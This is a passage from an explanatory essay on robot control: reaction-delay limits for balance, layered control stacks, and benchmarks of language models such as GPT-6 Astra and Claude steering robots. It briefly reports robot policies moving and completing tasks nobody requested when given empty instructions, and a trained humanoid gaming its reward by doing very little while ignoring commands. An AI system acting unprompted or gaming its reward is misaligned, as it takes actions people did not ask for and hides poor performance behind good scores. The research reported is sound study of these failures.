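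Muñoz Arias also tested the connectomes of one female and one male fly without such help. With either connectome, the fly extended its mouthparts in response to sugar and resisted when something pushed on a leg joint. It still resisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors, so this reflex hardly depends on the details of the body. But neither connectome could hold the body up, coordinate six legs or keep the fly stable in the air. Those abilities needed engineered controllers. With them, the fly walked at about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on the muscles or motors.

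The simulation doesn't show that a fly's brain can only work in a real fly. A connectome shows how many connections there are between two neurons but not how strong they are, and it leaves out most of the direct electrical links between neurons and the chemicals that change how they behave. The simulated body also stopped rotating sooner than a real fly does. With better data, more of the coordination might come from the brain itself.

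When a robot controlled by a language model succeeds, much of the skill may come from the software between the model and the motors. Replacing the model with a much weaker one, and changing nothing else, would help to show how much the model contributed.

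## Delay between thought and movement

A robot with a perfect body model can still fall over if it reacts too late. Suppose it starts to tip forward and its controller takes two seconds to work out the right push at the ankles. That push might have worked when the robot was only beginning to lean, but by now the robot is on the floor. A chess move is just as good after a minute's thought as after a second's, as long as the clock allows it, but a robot that is losing its balance leans further while its controller computes.

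### How late is too late

To estimate the longest delay a robot can survive, treat it as a heavy ball on top of a light rod of length l, with a motor at the ankle. If the rod leans by a small angle θ, gravity makes the lean accelerate by (g/l)θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The motor pushes back in proportion to the lean and to how fast the lean is changing, but its information is τ seconds old. Writing θ′ for the speed of the lean and θ″ for its acceleration:

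θ″ = (g/l)θ − p·θ(τ seconds ago) − d·θ′(τ seconds ago)

An engineer can choose p and d, which set how hard the motor pushes. For slow movements, the old lean is roughly θ − τθ′ + ½τ²θ″, and the old speed is roughly θ′ − τθ″. Putting these in and collecting terms gives:

(1 + ½pτ² − dτ)θ″ + (d − pτ)θ′ + (p − g/l)θ = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with some friction, which settles down only if all three brackets are positive. The third bracket requires p to be greater than g/l, so the push has to beat gravity. The other two require dτ to be more than pτ² but less than 1 + ½pτ². Both can be true only if ½pτ² is less than 1, and since p is greater than g/l:

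τ < √(2l/g)

*Virtual stick balancing* expresses the same limit in terms of the time the rod would take to swing back and forth if it hung downwards. The limit equals the time a dropped object takes to fall a distance l, which is about 0.38 seconds for a small humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres up.

A longer rod gives the controller more time to react. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, suggest trying this with an extendable pointer, which becomes harder to balance on a hand as it gets shorter.

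The formula assumes small leans, a rigid body with one joint, perfect measurements, a constant delay and a motor as strong as necessary. It also assumes that the robot can't take a step. Different assumptions give different limits. For a half-metre pendulum on a cart that a person pushes by hand, *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* calculates a limit of 0.23 seconds, while the simple formula would give 0.32.

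The formula also assumes a controller that reacts only to the latest lean and speed it has received. A cleverer controller can cope with a longer delay, but Leong and Doyle prove a limit that applies to every controller, however it makes its decisions. Measurements always contain small errors, and at worst the body's movement magnifies them by at least:

e^(τ√(g/l))

Here e is about 2.72. For the 0.7-metre robot, the minimum magnification works out as follows:

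| Source of delay | Length of delay | Errors grow at least |
|---|---|---|
| A standing person's balance responses | 0.10 to 0.16 seconds | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| A signal through optical fibre to the far side of the world and back | 0.19 seconds | 2 times |
| A person reacting to what they see | About 0.3 seconds | 3 times |
| A language model choosing an action | 2.5 to 5 seconds | 12,000 times or more |

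The last row uses the decision rates from *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an error of a tenth of a degree could grow into a sway of a third of a degree, which is harmless. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the same error would grow to more than 1,000 degrees, so the robot would have fallen over long before then.

### Where the time goes

The total delay is the sum of four parts, and a smarter mind can do something about only some of them:

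| Part of the delay | What takes the time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can be 33 milliseconds out of date | Faster sensors |
| Transmission | Signals travel from the body to the mind and back | Moving the mind closer to the body |
| Computation | The mind works out what to do | Faster chips, or fewer steps of reasoning |
| Motor response | Motors or muscles build up force and get the body moving | Stronger motors or lighter limbs |

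Transmission is already close to its physical limit, because optical fibres carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light (Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*). At that speed, signal travel would take up half of the robot's 0.38 seconds if the mind were in a data centre on the other side of the world, but less than a millisecond if the data centre were in the same city.

Sensing speed has a physical limit too. Sandberg explains that a fast sensor produces dim, noisy images because less light reaches it during each measurement. A camera that takes 1,000 pictures a second has at most a thousandth of a second to collect light for each one.

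Intelligence can sometimes shorten the computation. A mind that understands a problem well may need fewer steps to solve it. However, language models often get better answers to hard problems by reasoning for longer, and a falling robot doesn't have time for that. A smart mind could also work out in advance how to respond to each kind of stumble. It could shorten the other three parts of the delay only indirectly, for example by designing a better motor and getting someone to build it.

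In animals, computation accounts for little of the delay in the fastest responses. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, studied the reflex that tightens a muscle when it is stretched. Combining their own measurements with published ones, they estimated that the time from the stretch to the muscle's strongest pull is about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 180 in an elephant. Muscles accounted for about 70% of the delay, because they take time to build up force. The step closest to a decision, when one nerve cell passes the signal to another in the spinal cord, takes only about 0.7 milliseconds, so greater intelligence could save almost no time there.

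Larger animals also have more time to respond, since they fall and stride more slowly. At the speed where a trot turns into a gallop, the reflex takes up about 25% of the time a shrew's foot is on the ground and about 60% of the time an elephant's is. So the elephant is at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the 18-fold difference in delay suggests.

### Prediction and surprise

A forward model can make up for some of the delay. If the latest measurement is 0.3 seconds old, the controller can start from it, add the effects of the commands sent since, and calculate where the body should be now. It can then base its next command on that position.

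People seem able to learn something like this. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* (2021), Rasman, Forbes and colleagues strapped volunteers to a motorized board that could tilt up to 6 degrees forwards and 3 backwards, roughly as far as a standing person can lean without falling. The volunteers pushed with their feet as if standing normally, and a computer tilted the board as their bodies would have moved, but with a delay added to the 100 to 160 milliseconds that the body's own nerves and muscles need.

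Earlier models of balance predicted that people could cope with a delay of at most about 300 to 340 milliseconds. At first the volunteers did about as badly as predicted. With 200 milliseconds or more of added delay, everyone hit the limits at least once a minute. Sixteen people then practised with an added delay of 400 milliseconds for 20 minutes a day over five days. In the first minute they hit the limits 18 times on average and stayed between them 64% of the time. By the last minute they stayed between them 97% of the time, and those who came back three months later started at 88%.

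They never stood as steadily as usual, though. Even at its lowest, the variance in their sway speed was about 38 times higher than with almost no added delay. The board also caught them whenever they would have fallen, and they could still feel the pressure under their feet without added delay. A follow-up study, *Learning to stand with sensorimotor delays generalizes across directions*, found that practice in one direction also helped people balance in the other. This suggests they had learned something about the delay itself, not only a routine for particular muscles.

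The only outside disturbance to these volunteers was a weak electrical signal that some of them received behind the ears. Rasman and colleagues note that, in theory, an ideal controller could keep a person standing with a delay of more than 500 milliseconds, but this ability declines quickly when outside forces disturb the body. A forward model predicts movement from the commands the controller has sent, so it can't predict that somebody is about to bump into the robot.

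Suppose someone shoves the 0.7-metre robot from behind, and its centre of mass starts moving at 0.2 metres a second. Until the first measurement of the shove takes effect, the forward model will calculate that the robot is still upright, and the motors won't correct the lean. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot will lean by 1.7 degrees before it starts to respond. With 0.3 seconds it will lean by 6 degrees, which is as far as Rasman and colleagues let their volunteers lean, and with 0.5 seconds it will lean by 14 degrees. Better predictions of the robot's own movements wouldn't reduce these angles.

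If the robot saw the person coming a second before the shove, it could lean back or move a foot in time. A prediction can cancel the delay completely if it comes early enough, and intelligence should help most with making such predictions. A smarter mind could sometimes notice that the floor is wet or that a child is about to run past, and prepare. It could also walk more slowly or hold a rail when it couldn't tell what was coming. But however intelligent it was, it couldn't predict that a floorboard with no visible damage would give way.

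After a surprise, a response planned in advance is usually faster than continuous correction. In *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026) modelled mammals of every size swinging a leg forward after a trip. A one-kilogram animal has a sensorimotor delay of about 31 milliseconds. It would take 199 milliseconds to finish the movement if it kept comparing the leg's position with the target and correcting the difference, but 62 milliseconds if it launched a planned movement. During a sprint, the leg normally swings forward in about 148 milliseconds, so in this model only the planned movement would be fast enough.

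Continuous correction was slow even though the muscles had plenty of strength left. A strong correction based on old information would overshoot, so the controller could use only gentle force. A planned movement could use full strength from the start, which made it about four times as fast in the smallest animals and about twice as fast in the largest.

Mohamed Thangal and colleagues gave their modeled animals a very simple correcting system, whereas real nervous systems can combine correction with prediction. A planned movement works only if the plan is right. If the leg has caught on something heavier than expected, the animal needs its senses to detect this.

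The body's mechanics can help because they respond without delay. *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* explains that a person who stiffens their ankles falls more slowly, so a disturbance grows less before the nerves can respond. McGeer's walker had no sensors and recovered from small disturbances through its mechanics alone.

### Fast minds in slow bodies

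The mind could also be faster than the body. A one-second reach for a cup would seem to last about 17 minutes to a mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an even faster mind in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. It runs at 10,000 times human speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. In Bostrom's example, a friend drops a teacup and the mind watches it fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup actually falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes to this mind, somewhat less than Bostrom suggests.

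Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects, which can change as quickly as it thinks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to his book, Bostrom also suggests that the mind might cope with a slow world by being very small.

This gives a fast mind a reason to avoid physical work, but it doesn't make the mind bad at it. Balancing would be easier, since the computation would take almost no time and only the delays in the sensors, signals and motors would remain. Every reach, though, would take 17 minutes of the mind's time, which it could have used for something else. It might recover some of that time by controlling hundreds of robots at once, attending to each briefly in turn.

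The economist Robin Hanson developed the idea of small bodies in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future in which most workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Hanson expects most ems to live and work in virtual reality, but he argues that those with robot bodies should have bodies that shrink in proportion to their minds' speed. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human, and a body two millimetres tall would feel natural to it.

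There is a good physical reason for this rule. Imagine two robots with the same shape and materials, one of them 1,000 times shorter than the other. A motor's or muscle's strength depends roughly on its cross-section, so the small robot is a million times weaker, but it is also a billion times lighter. It can therefore accelerate its arm 1,000 times harder, over a distance 1,000 times shorter:

time to reach = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration)

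Both changes make the reach quicker, and together they make it 1,000 times quicker, as Hanson's rule requires. Sandberg also notes that the response times of many physical systems are proportional to their size.

Gravity is an exception to the rule because it accelerates small and large bodies equally. In the balance formula, time is proportional to the square root of length, so a body 1,000 times shorter falls over only about 32 times faster. An adult's centre of mass is about 0.9 metres above the ankles, which gives a limit of 0.43 seconds. The limit for a two-millimetre body is about 14 milliseconds, which would seem like 14 seconds to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. For a fall to seem as quick to the em as it does to us, its body would have to be a million times shorter than ours, about the size of a bacterium.

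Studies of animals support both patterns. *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* reports that the time muscles need to start moving a limb or the whole body increases almost in proportion to the animal's length, as Hanson's rule predicts. Stride time increases more slowly with length. More and Donelan's figures imply that an elephant's legs are about 100 times as long as a shrew's, but that its strides take only about seven times as long.

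Slow falls would give an em plenty of time to keep its balance, but walking would be harder. A walking body swings over each leg in an arc, and gravity has to hold it down. This limits walking speed to about √(gl), where l is now the length of the leg. The limit is about 3 metres a second for a person and 0.1 for a body with one-millimetre legs. To walk at what felt like a normal pace, the em would have to move at about human walking speed, 1.4 metres a second, and it would fly off the ground at the first step. It would need to cling to surfaces as insects do, or get around in some other way.

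Hanson's rule therefore works well for reaching but badly for walking. A more practical problem is that many physical jobs involve objects made for people. A two-millimetre robot can't lift a plate, so a fast mind that wanted to load a dishwasher would need a large, slow arm. The mind would probably do better to think about something else while a simpler program controlled the arm.

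## How control is divided between a slow reasoner and fast controllers

Engineers usually deal with delay by dividing the work. A slow program with broad knowledge decides what to do, and faster, simpler programs below it produce the movements and keep the robot upright. This arrangement is called a control stack.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a plate on the stove. The top layer of control is a reasoner, usually a language model, that processes a camera picture every few seconds. It finds the plate and the stove and chooses the next step, such as "pick up the plate". The middle layer, called a policy, uses this step and newer pictures to set targets for the joints many times a second. If the plate slides, the policy can follow it without waiting for the reasoner. The bottom layer, a motor controller, compares each joint's angle with its target hundreds of times a second and adjusts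 the motor.

The motor controller's rule can be very simple. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* gives a common one:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × speed

Torque is turning force, and Kp and Kd are numbers that engineers choose. Say Kp is 2 and Kd is 0.1, with angles in degrees and torque in newton-metres. If the elbow is at rest at 45 degrees and its target is 50, the motor applies a torque of 2 × 5 = 10. When the elbow reaches 48 degrees at a speed of 60 degrees a second, the torque is 2 × 2 − 0.1 × 60 = −2, so the motor is already braking. The calculation uses no information about plates or stoves, and a cheap chip can repeat it hundreds of times a second.

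Animals divide the work in a similar way. The spinal cord produces the stretch reflex without waiting for a command from the brain. In 1966 the Soviet physiologists Mark Shik, Fyodor Severin and Grigory Orlovsky disconnected the upper brain of cats from the brainstem and spinal cord. When they applied an electric current to one area of the brainstem, the cats walked on a treadmill, and a stronger current made them trot and then gallop. The current set little more than how vigorously the cats moved, while circuits lower down controlled which muscles contracted and when.

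The comparison with the nervous system has limits. Signals there travel both up and down between many levels, and in people some nerve cells connect the brain's motor cortex almost directly to the muscles of the fingers. But the lower levels normally handle much of the control of movement, as Ian Waterman found when he lost the feedback from his limbs.

### The layers of one humanoid

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDOFF*, describe a complete stack for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They had it do jobs such as picking up a shampoo bottle and putting it in a bin. A plate would go through the same layers:

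| Layer | How often it runs | What it would do with the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | About once every 17 minutes | Split the instruction into smaller tasks |
| Vision-language model | Every 10 seconds | Find the plate and the stove in the camera picture |
| Skill selector | 1 to 50 times a second | Set the body's height and the position of each wrist |
| Whole-body controller | 50 times a second | Choose a target for every joint |
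| Joint controllers | 500 times a second | Drive the motors |

The upper layers control the body with only ten numbers. Three set how fast the robot walks forwards, walks sideways and turns, one sets the height of its body, and six give the positions of its two wrists. If the height is low and the wrists are far forward, the robot squats and reaches, although none of the numbers directly sets the position of its knees.

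The whole-body controller learned from three separately trained policies: one that imitated recorded human movements, one that walked at any commanded speed, and one that got up after a fall. In simulation, the finished controller got up from 90% of 500 fallen positions, taking 3.2 seconds on average, and then always resumed walking as commanded. The robot could therefore fall, get up and walk on before the vision-language model processed another image. Another version, trained with very strong pushes, never learned to get up, because each fall ended the training run before the robot could try.

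Staying upright was easier for the robot than handling objects. It never fell in 2,500 simulated trials across five tasks, but its success rate ranged from 100% for moving objects with both hands to 67% for picking something up from a squat.

The company Figure uses a similar arrangement. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow reasoner sits above a policy that runs 200 times a second and a balance controller that runs 1,000 times a second. The balance controller is a neural network with 10 million adjustable numbers. The reasoner in an earlier version, described in Figure's *Helix*, had 7 billion. If these sizes are typical, keeping a robot on its feet takes a far smaller network than understanding a request, though the smaller network has to run much faster.

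### One model, several ways of controlling a robot

Berman and colleagues measured how much a language model's success depends on which layers it has to replace. They gave twelve models a range of bodies: simple simulated machines such as a pendulum, a simulated humanoid and four-legged robot, and a simulated arm. They also tried some models on a real four-legged robot. There were four ways of controlling these bodies:

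| What the model does | Main results |
|---|---|
| Chooses each force or small movement itself | Mostly failed, though one model could keep the four-legged robot balanced |
| Writes a program that controls the robot | Several models balanced the four-legged robot, but none got the humanoid up from the floor |
| Trains a new policy by trial and error | Usually worse than writing a program for the simple machines |
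| Gives orders to an existing policy | Simple navigation and some handling of objects worked |

A model's score depended as much on the body and the means of control as on the model itself, so the same model could look capable in one setup and incapable in another.

The tests of direct control paused the simulation of the legged robots while the model was deciding, which made the task easier. Balancing in real time would have needed about 83 decisions a second, and the models made 0.2 to 0.4, which is at least 200 times too slow. Writing a program avoids this problem, because the model can take several minutes to write it and the program then runs at full speed. A slow reasoner can therefore supply its own fast controller if it understands the body well enough to write one, but none of the models understood the humanoid that well.

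An arm fixed to a table can't fall over, so delay matters much less. Even so, the models controlling one directly succeeded in only 0 to 5.5% of trials across 40 kitchen tasks, including putting a plate on the stove. Newer models often reached the right object, and sometimes grasped it, before failing.

Much of the difficulty was in working out where things were. The researchers gave the models a pointing tool, a small red X that they could move around the picture from the gripper's camera to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. The tool raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Distance maps and coloured outlines of the objects contained similar information but made little difference. For the four-legged robot, a compass reading in degrees worked better overall than any of the visual aids.

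Some aids could also mislead. While steering the real robot with a crosshair in the middle of its view, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded that it was out of the way. The robot then walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

### When help makes things worse

A reasoner can also supervise a policy, accepting some of its movements and replacing others. Berman and colleagues tried this with a policy called MolmoAct, which had learned the 40 kitchen tasks. Every language model did much better supervising MolmoAct than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct did unsupervised. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, did worse than two older versions of Claude because it replaced the policy's movements too often.

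The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Several of the stronger models made some progress, but only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share. The most recent versions of Claude deferred less on these tasks than on the familiar ones. Some older models deferred about as often as before, which suggests that they weren't judging the policy's proposals at all.

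A simple calculation shows how the same supervisor can help in one case and do harm in the other. Let f be the share of the policy's proposals that are wrong, h the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor replaces, a the share of good proposals that it replaces by mistake, and c the chance that a replacement works. Then the change in the share of good movements is:

f × h × c − (1 − f) × a × (1 − c)

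Suppose the supervisor replaces 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of good ones, and half of its replacements work. If the policy is wrong 5% of the time, the supervisor repairs 2 movements in every 100 and spoils nearly 5. If the policy is wrong half the time, it repairs 20 and spoils 2 or 3. With these numbers, the supervisor repairs more movements than it spoils only if the policy is wrong more than about 11% of the time. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of one another, which real mistakes aren't, but the pattern matches what the researchers found.

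### GPT-6 Astra alone and with a policy

In September 2026 a team at the robotics company Galbot ran a larger comparison with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* tested the model in simulation, both alone and with a policy called π0.5. When Astra worked alone, it chose where the gripper should go and a standard geometric calculation converted that position into joint angles, so it still relied on a lower layer of control. When it shared control, it either accepted the start of a movement that π0.5 proposed or replaced it with a short correction.

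| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, mostly two-armed tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, mostly moving objects with one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, kitchen tasks with a moving base | 23% | 33% | 39% |

The 16% comes from published results that the team adjusted to match its selection of tasks. The team deliberately chose many tasks that were hard for π0.5, so the gain from adding Astra may be larger than on typical tasks. It also allowed Astra repeat attempts on RoboLab. The first two tests had 50 attempts each and the third had 75, so small differences could be due to chance.

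The large differences still make sense, because π0.5 had trained on the RoboDojo tasks but not on the RoboLab test tasks. The RoboDojo tasks included folding clothes and building a tower. π0.5 could coordinate two arms, and Astra could correct it when it went for the wrong object or missed a grasp. Together they folded the clothes in all five attempts, while Astra alone succeeded in two. The RoboLab tasks were simple enough for Astra to plan without help. π0.5's proposals for them were often poor, and reviewing them may have done more harm than good.

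The results on RoboCasa follow the same pattern. On new combinations of skills, Astra succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts alone and 9 of 25 with π0.5. On tasks π0.5 had been trained on, Astra did better with π0.5 than alone. But when setting up a coffee mug, Astra failed all five attempts both alone and with π0.5, although π0.5 by itself had succeeded in three of five.

Astra scored 98% on RoboLab, far above the 5.5% that Mythos Preview reached in the July study. Both the tasks and the models differed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

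### Which commands to expose

Engineers have to decide which commands the reasoner can give the body. The Galbot team tried commands at both extremes. In one experiment, Astra had to specify a humanoid's whole movement for each half-second with 1,625 numbers, 65 for each of 25 moments. A separate controller then tried to carry out the movement.

Astra made five attempts to cross an obstacle course this way. On the first, the robot fell. On the next three, it stayed upright but hardly moved towards the goal. On the fifth, it stayed upright for the full 30 seconds and got 2.6 metres closer, but was still 6.5 metres short. Those 30 seconds took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulation waited during each call. A specialised planner took about 0.08 seconds for each plan and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

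Delay alone can't explain this failure, because the simulated robot waited. The harder part was making 1,625 numbers describe a single movement, with the legs, hips and speed all consistent.

Astra did much better when it gave commands to move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It followed written directions through unfamiliar buildings and reached the goal in 46 of 50 trials on one set of routes and 39 of 50 on another. It succeeded more often than any specialised navigation policy the team ran on the same routes. But the simulator carried out every move, so these tests involved no balancing.

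Simple commands make control easier but limit what the reasoner can make the body do. The humanoid that Yang and colleagues built can't dance, because its controller never learned to and ten numbers can't describe a dance. The 1,625 numbers could describe one, but a model would have to produce them correctly.

Some skills are hard to reduce to a few commands. The Galbot team had Astra control the individual joints of a robot hand that was already holding a small block, and told it to keep turning the block at a set speed. Astra never dropped the block in five attempts, but it kept the block close to the target angle only 4% of the time, compared with 64% for a policy trained for that task. To keep turning an object, some fingers have to let go and find a new grip while the others hold on, but Astra mostly held on without changing its grip.

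The reasoner also needs the right information from the body. When a humanoid passed a carton from one hand to the other, Astra sometimes treated closed fingers as a secure grip while the table or the other hand was still supporting the weight. The team revised Astra's instructions, telling it to check that the whole carton rose with the hand before continuing. A sensor that measured the load on each hand might have shown more directly whether the grip was secure.

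### How often to intervene

In the RoboDojo test, 85.6% of the steps followed π0.5 and 14.4% came from Astra. But Astra still had to review π0.5's proposals about once for every half-second of movement. Leaving most of the movement to π0.5 therefore reduced the text and image data Astra processed by only 45%.

*FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same two models but had Astra review less often as the system gained experience. Its program records how each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, went in earlier attempts. After several successes, it lets the policy run longer between reviews. It calls Astra more often when the scene looks unfamiliar or resembles an earlier failure, and has Astra check every movement while the robot recovers from a mistake.

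As the system gained experience over four tasks, its average time per attempt fell from 85.5 minutes to 52. It succeeded in 63 of 65 attempts, averaging a 97% success rate across the tasks, compared with 80% in the Galbot team's study. The comparison is rough because the Galbot figure is based on only five attempts per task, but it suggests that fewer reviews needn't mean more failures. Even 52 minutes is extremely slow, since the robot moved for an average of 34 seconds per attempt in the Galbot team's runs on this benchmark.

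More frequent reviews also don't help if the reviewer can't see what is wrong. In one failed attempt at folding clothes, Astra reviewed the work 20 times and never started a recovery.

Moving without looking is usually worse. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, models had to plan every command for walking down an L-shaped corridor before setting off, with no camera to help them correct mistakes. Most improved after a few practice runs, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

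### When to defer

A reasoner should defer to the policy when the policy is more likely to succeed than the reasoner's own correction. To apply this rule, the reasoner has to estimate both probabilities, and a capable model may overestimate its own chance of success, as Mythos Preview apparently did. A record of what happened after earlier interventions would be a better basis for that estimate than the model's confidence.

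*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) takes this approach with a program that steers a policy only by rewording its instructions. It measures how much better the policy does with the new wording than with the original. The researchers also calibrate the program so that it doesn't interfere unnecessarily in unfamiliar situations.

This is compatible with Berman and colleagues' finding that interference helps on unfamiliar tasks, because their tasks were unfamiliar to the policy, while language models had some information about what a correct result would look like. If a situation is also unfamiliar to the supervisor, there is much less reason to expect its correction to be an improvement.

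### What the body does while the reasoner is silent

A reasoner that takes several seconds to think sends no commands most of the time. A robot arm mounted on a table can stop and wait, but a humanoid that switches off its motors will collapse, so a lower layer has to keep controlling them while the reasoner thinks.

One solution is to send the body movements in short batches, so that it can keep moving while the next batch is prepared. In *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control*, a policy sends a real humanoid six movements at a time, each lasting a fiftieth of a second. After four, the policy starts preparing the next six while the robot carries out the rest. When the new batch arrives, the system discards any movements whose time has already passed. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) uses a similar method, blending each new batch into the last while a separate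 controller keeps the robot balanced.

Gaps of a few hundredths of a second are easy to cover this way, but a reasoner may go much longer without sending a new goal. Figure's policy keeps pursuing the latest goal until a new one arrives. That is sensible if the goal is still right, but not if, for example, a child has just put a hand on the stove. The humanoid in *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* returns to a standing pose after finishing each command, which is a safer way to wait for the next one.

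Many policies have no such resting state. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six moved the robot in every trial. Five of them completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94% of trials, depending on the policy. The available tasks included opening a drawer and turning on the stove.

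The policies had learned from demonstrations in which a robot always did something, so they had no examples of staying still. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of them. A separate check stopped five of the six policies when the instruction was empty or meaningless. It compared the movement a policy generated for the given instruction with the one it generated for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same.

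However, a meaningful instruction can still be impossible to follow, such as a request for an object that isn't there. Jang and colleagues trained one policy to stay still when it had no task, but it started moving when they gave it impossible instructions. A reasoner therefore can't rely on saying nothing to stop the body, and may not be able to rely on words at all. It needs a stop command that acts directly on a lower layer.

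Training can also make a robot too cautious. When trained without parts of its reward, the standing humanoid learned to avoid penalties for falling by doing very little. It succeeded more than 99% of the time by the study's measure, while largely ignoring its instructions.

### Whose intelligence it is

When such a robot puts the plate on the stove, it is hard to say how much each part of the system contributed. Counting steps is misleading, because a few steps may prevent a failure. Astra produced only 14.4% of the steps on RoboDojo, but the combined system succeeded about three times as often as π0.5 had alone.

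Changing one part at a time is more informative. Removing π0.5 made no real difference on RoboLab, so the success there came mainly from Astra, with help from the geometry that turned its choices into joint angles. For walking, however, the Galbot team improved the score without Astra by increasing the step frequency of a simulated humanoid that followed a fixed script. The average rose from 706 to 747 with the same commands, so a higher score does not necessarily come from a smarter reasoner.

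We rarely ask which part of a person's nervous system controlled most of an action, because the layers develop together and nobody can replace a spinal cord. We just say that the person walked to the shop. But engineers can replace a robot's policy in an afternoon, so a claim about what an AI model can do with a body means little without a description of the layers below the model.

This also means that a mind doesn't need every bodily skill itself. A language model that can't balance could walk if somebody connected it to a good controller. It would still be limited to movements that the controller could produce and that the controller's commands could describe. To make other movements, it would have to train new controllers, which models have begun to do. Given up to four hours and a simulator, the better models in Berman and colleagues' study trained policies that got the four-legged robot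 to its feet reasonably well, but none could do the same for the humanoid.

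## What happened when general-purpose AI models were given robot bodies

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made them very good at it, with little effort. Abstract reasoning, he thought, is so recent that people are still rather bad at it, so machines can match them more easily.

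The paradox leaves open whether a machine that learned to reason first could then use that reasoning to control a body. Researchers got a good chance to test this when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after several attempts. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra wasn't very useful for robotics yet, but that its abilities had "kind of shocked people".

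People who post videos choose which attempts to show, so benchmarks are better evidence.

### A language model at the top of a robot ranking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark that the Galbot team also used. They ran all 42 tasks 50 times each, with no trained policy between the model and the robot. At each turn, Astra received pictures from three cameras and the positions of two robot arms. As in the Galbot tests, it chose where a gripper should go, not the joint angles. The next message included the distance between where the gripper ended up and its target.

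Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. That put it above all 40 robot policies on the public ranking, although their developers had trained them specifically to control robots. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the policies did not. Here is how it compared with the best of them, called DM0.5:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
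|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Coping with changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Completing long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Moving precisely | 4.0% | 16.8% |

The differences on single tasks were even larger. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging numbers to form the largest possible number, while no policy reached even 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In a task based on mahjong, it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's but failed all 50 attempts, while one policy succeeded in 90%. Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the request and worst when it was the movement, which is roughly what we would expect from Moravec's paradox.

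OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% of attempts with the same equipment. A much smaller improvement in each movement could have produced this 25-fold difference, so it doesn't show that Astra had an ability GPT-5.5 lacked entirely. If a task requires 20 successful movements, a model that gets each one right 79% of the time will complete the task 0.79²⁰ of the time, or about 0.9%. At 93% per movement, the figure is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%. Steady progress on individual movements can therefore look like a sudden leap in completed tasks. This calculation is simplified, because real movements aren't independent and a robot can often repeat one that failed.

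Zhang and colleagues also tested Astra when its body stopped behaving as expected, using eight scenes in which it had already picked up the right object. It succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, and in four with the directions of movement reversed. In one of those four, it noted that it had forward and back the wrong way round. When the researchers added a random error averaging 10 centimetres to every movement, it succeeded in three. So Astra could sometimes correct a wrong model of its body while it worked, though with one attempt per scene, some successes may have been luck.

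### Demonstrations and ten times more steps

Giving Astra a single demonstration lowered its success rate. On 340 matched attempts, it succeeded 22.9% of the time without a demonstration, 17.9% with one in pictures and 12.9% with a written description of one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that didn't fit the new scene.

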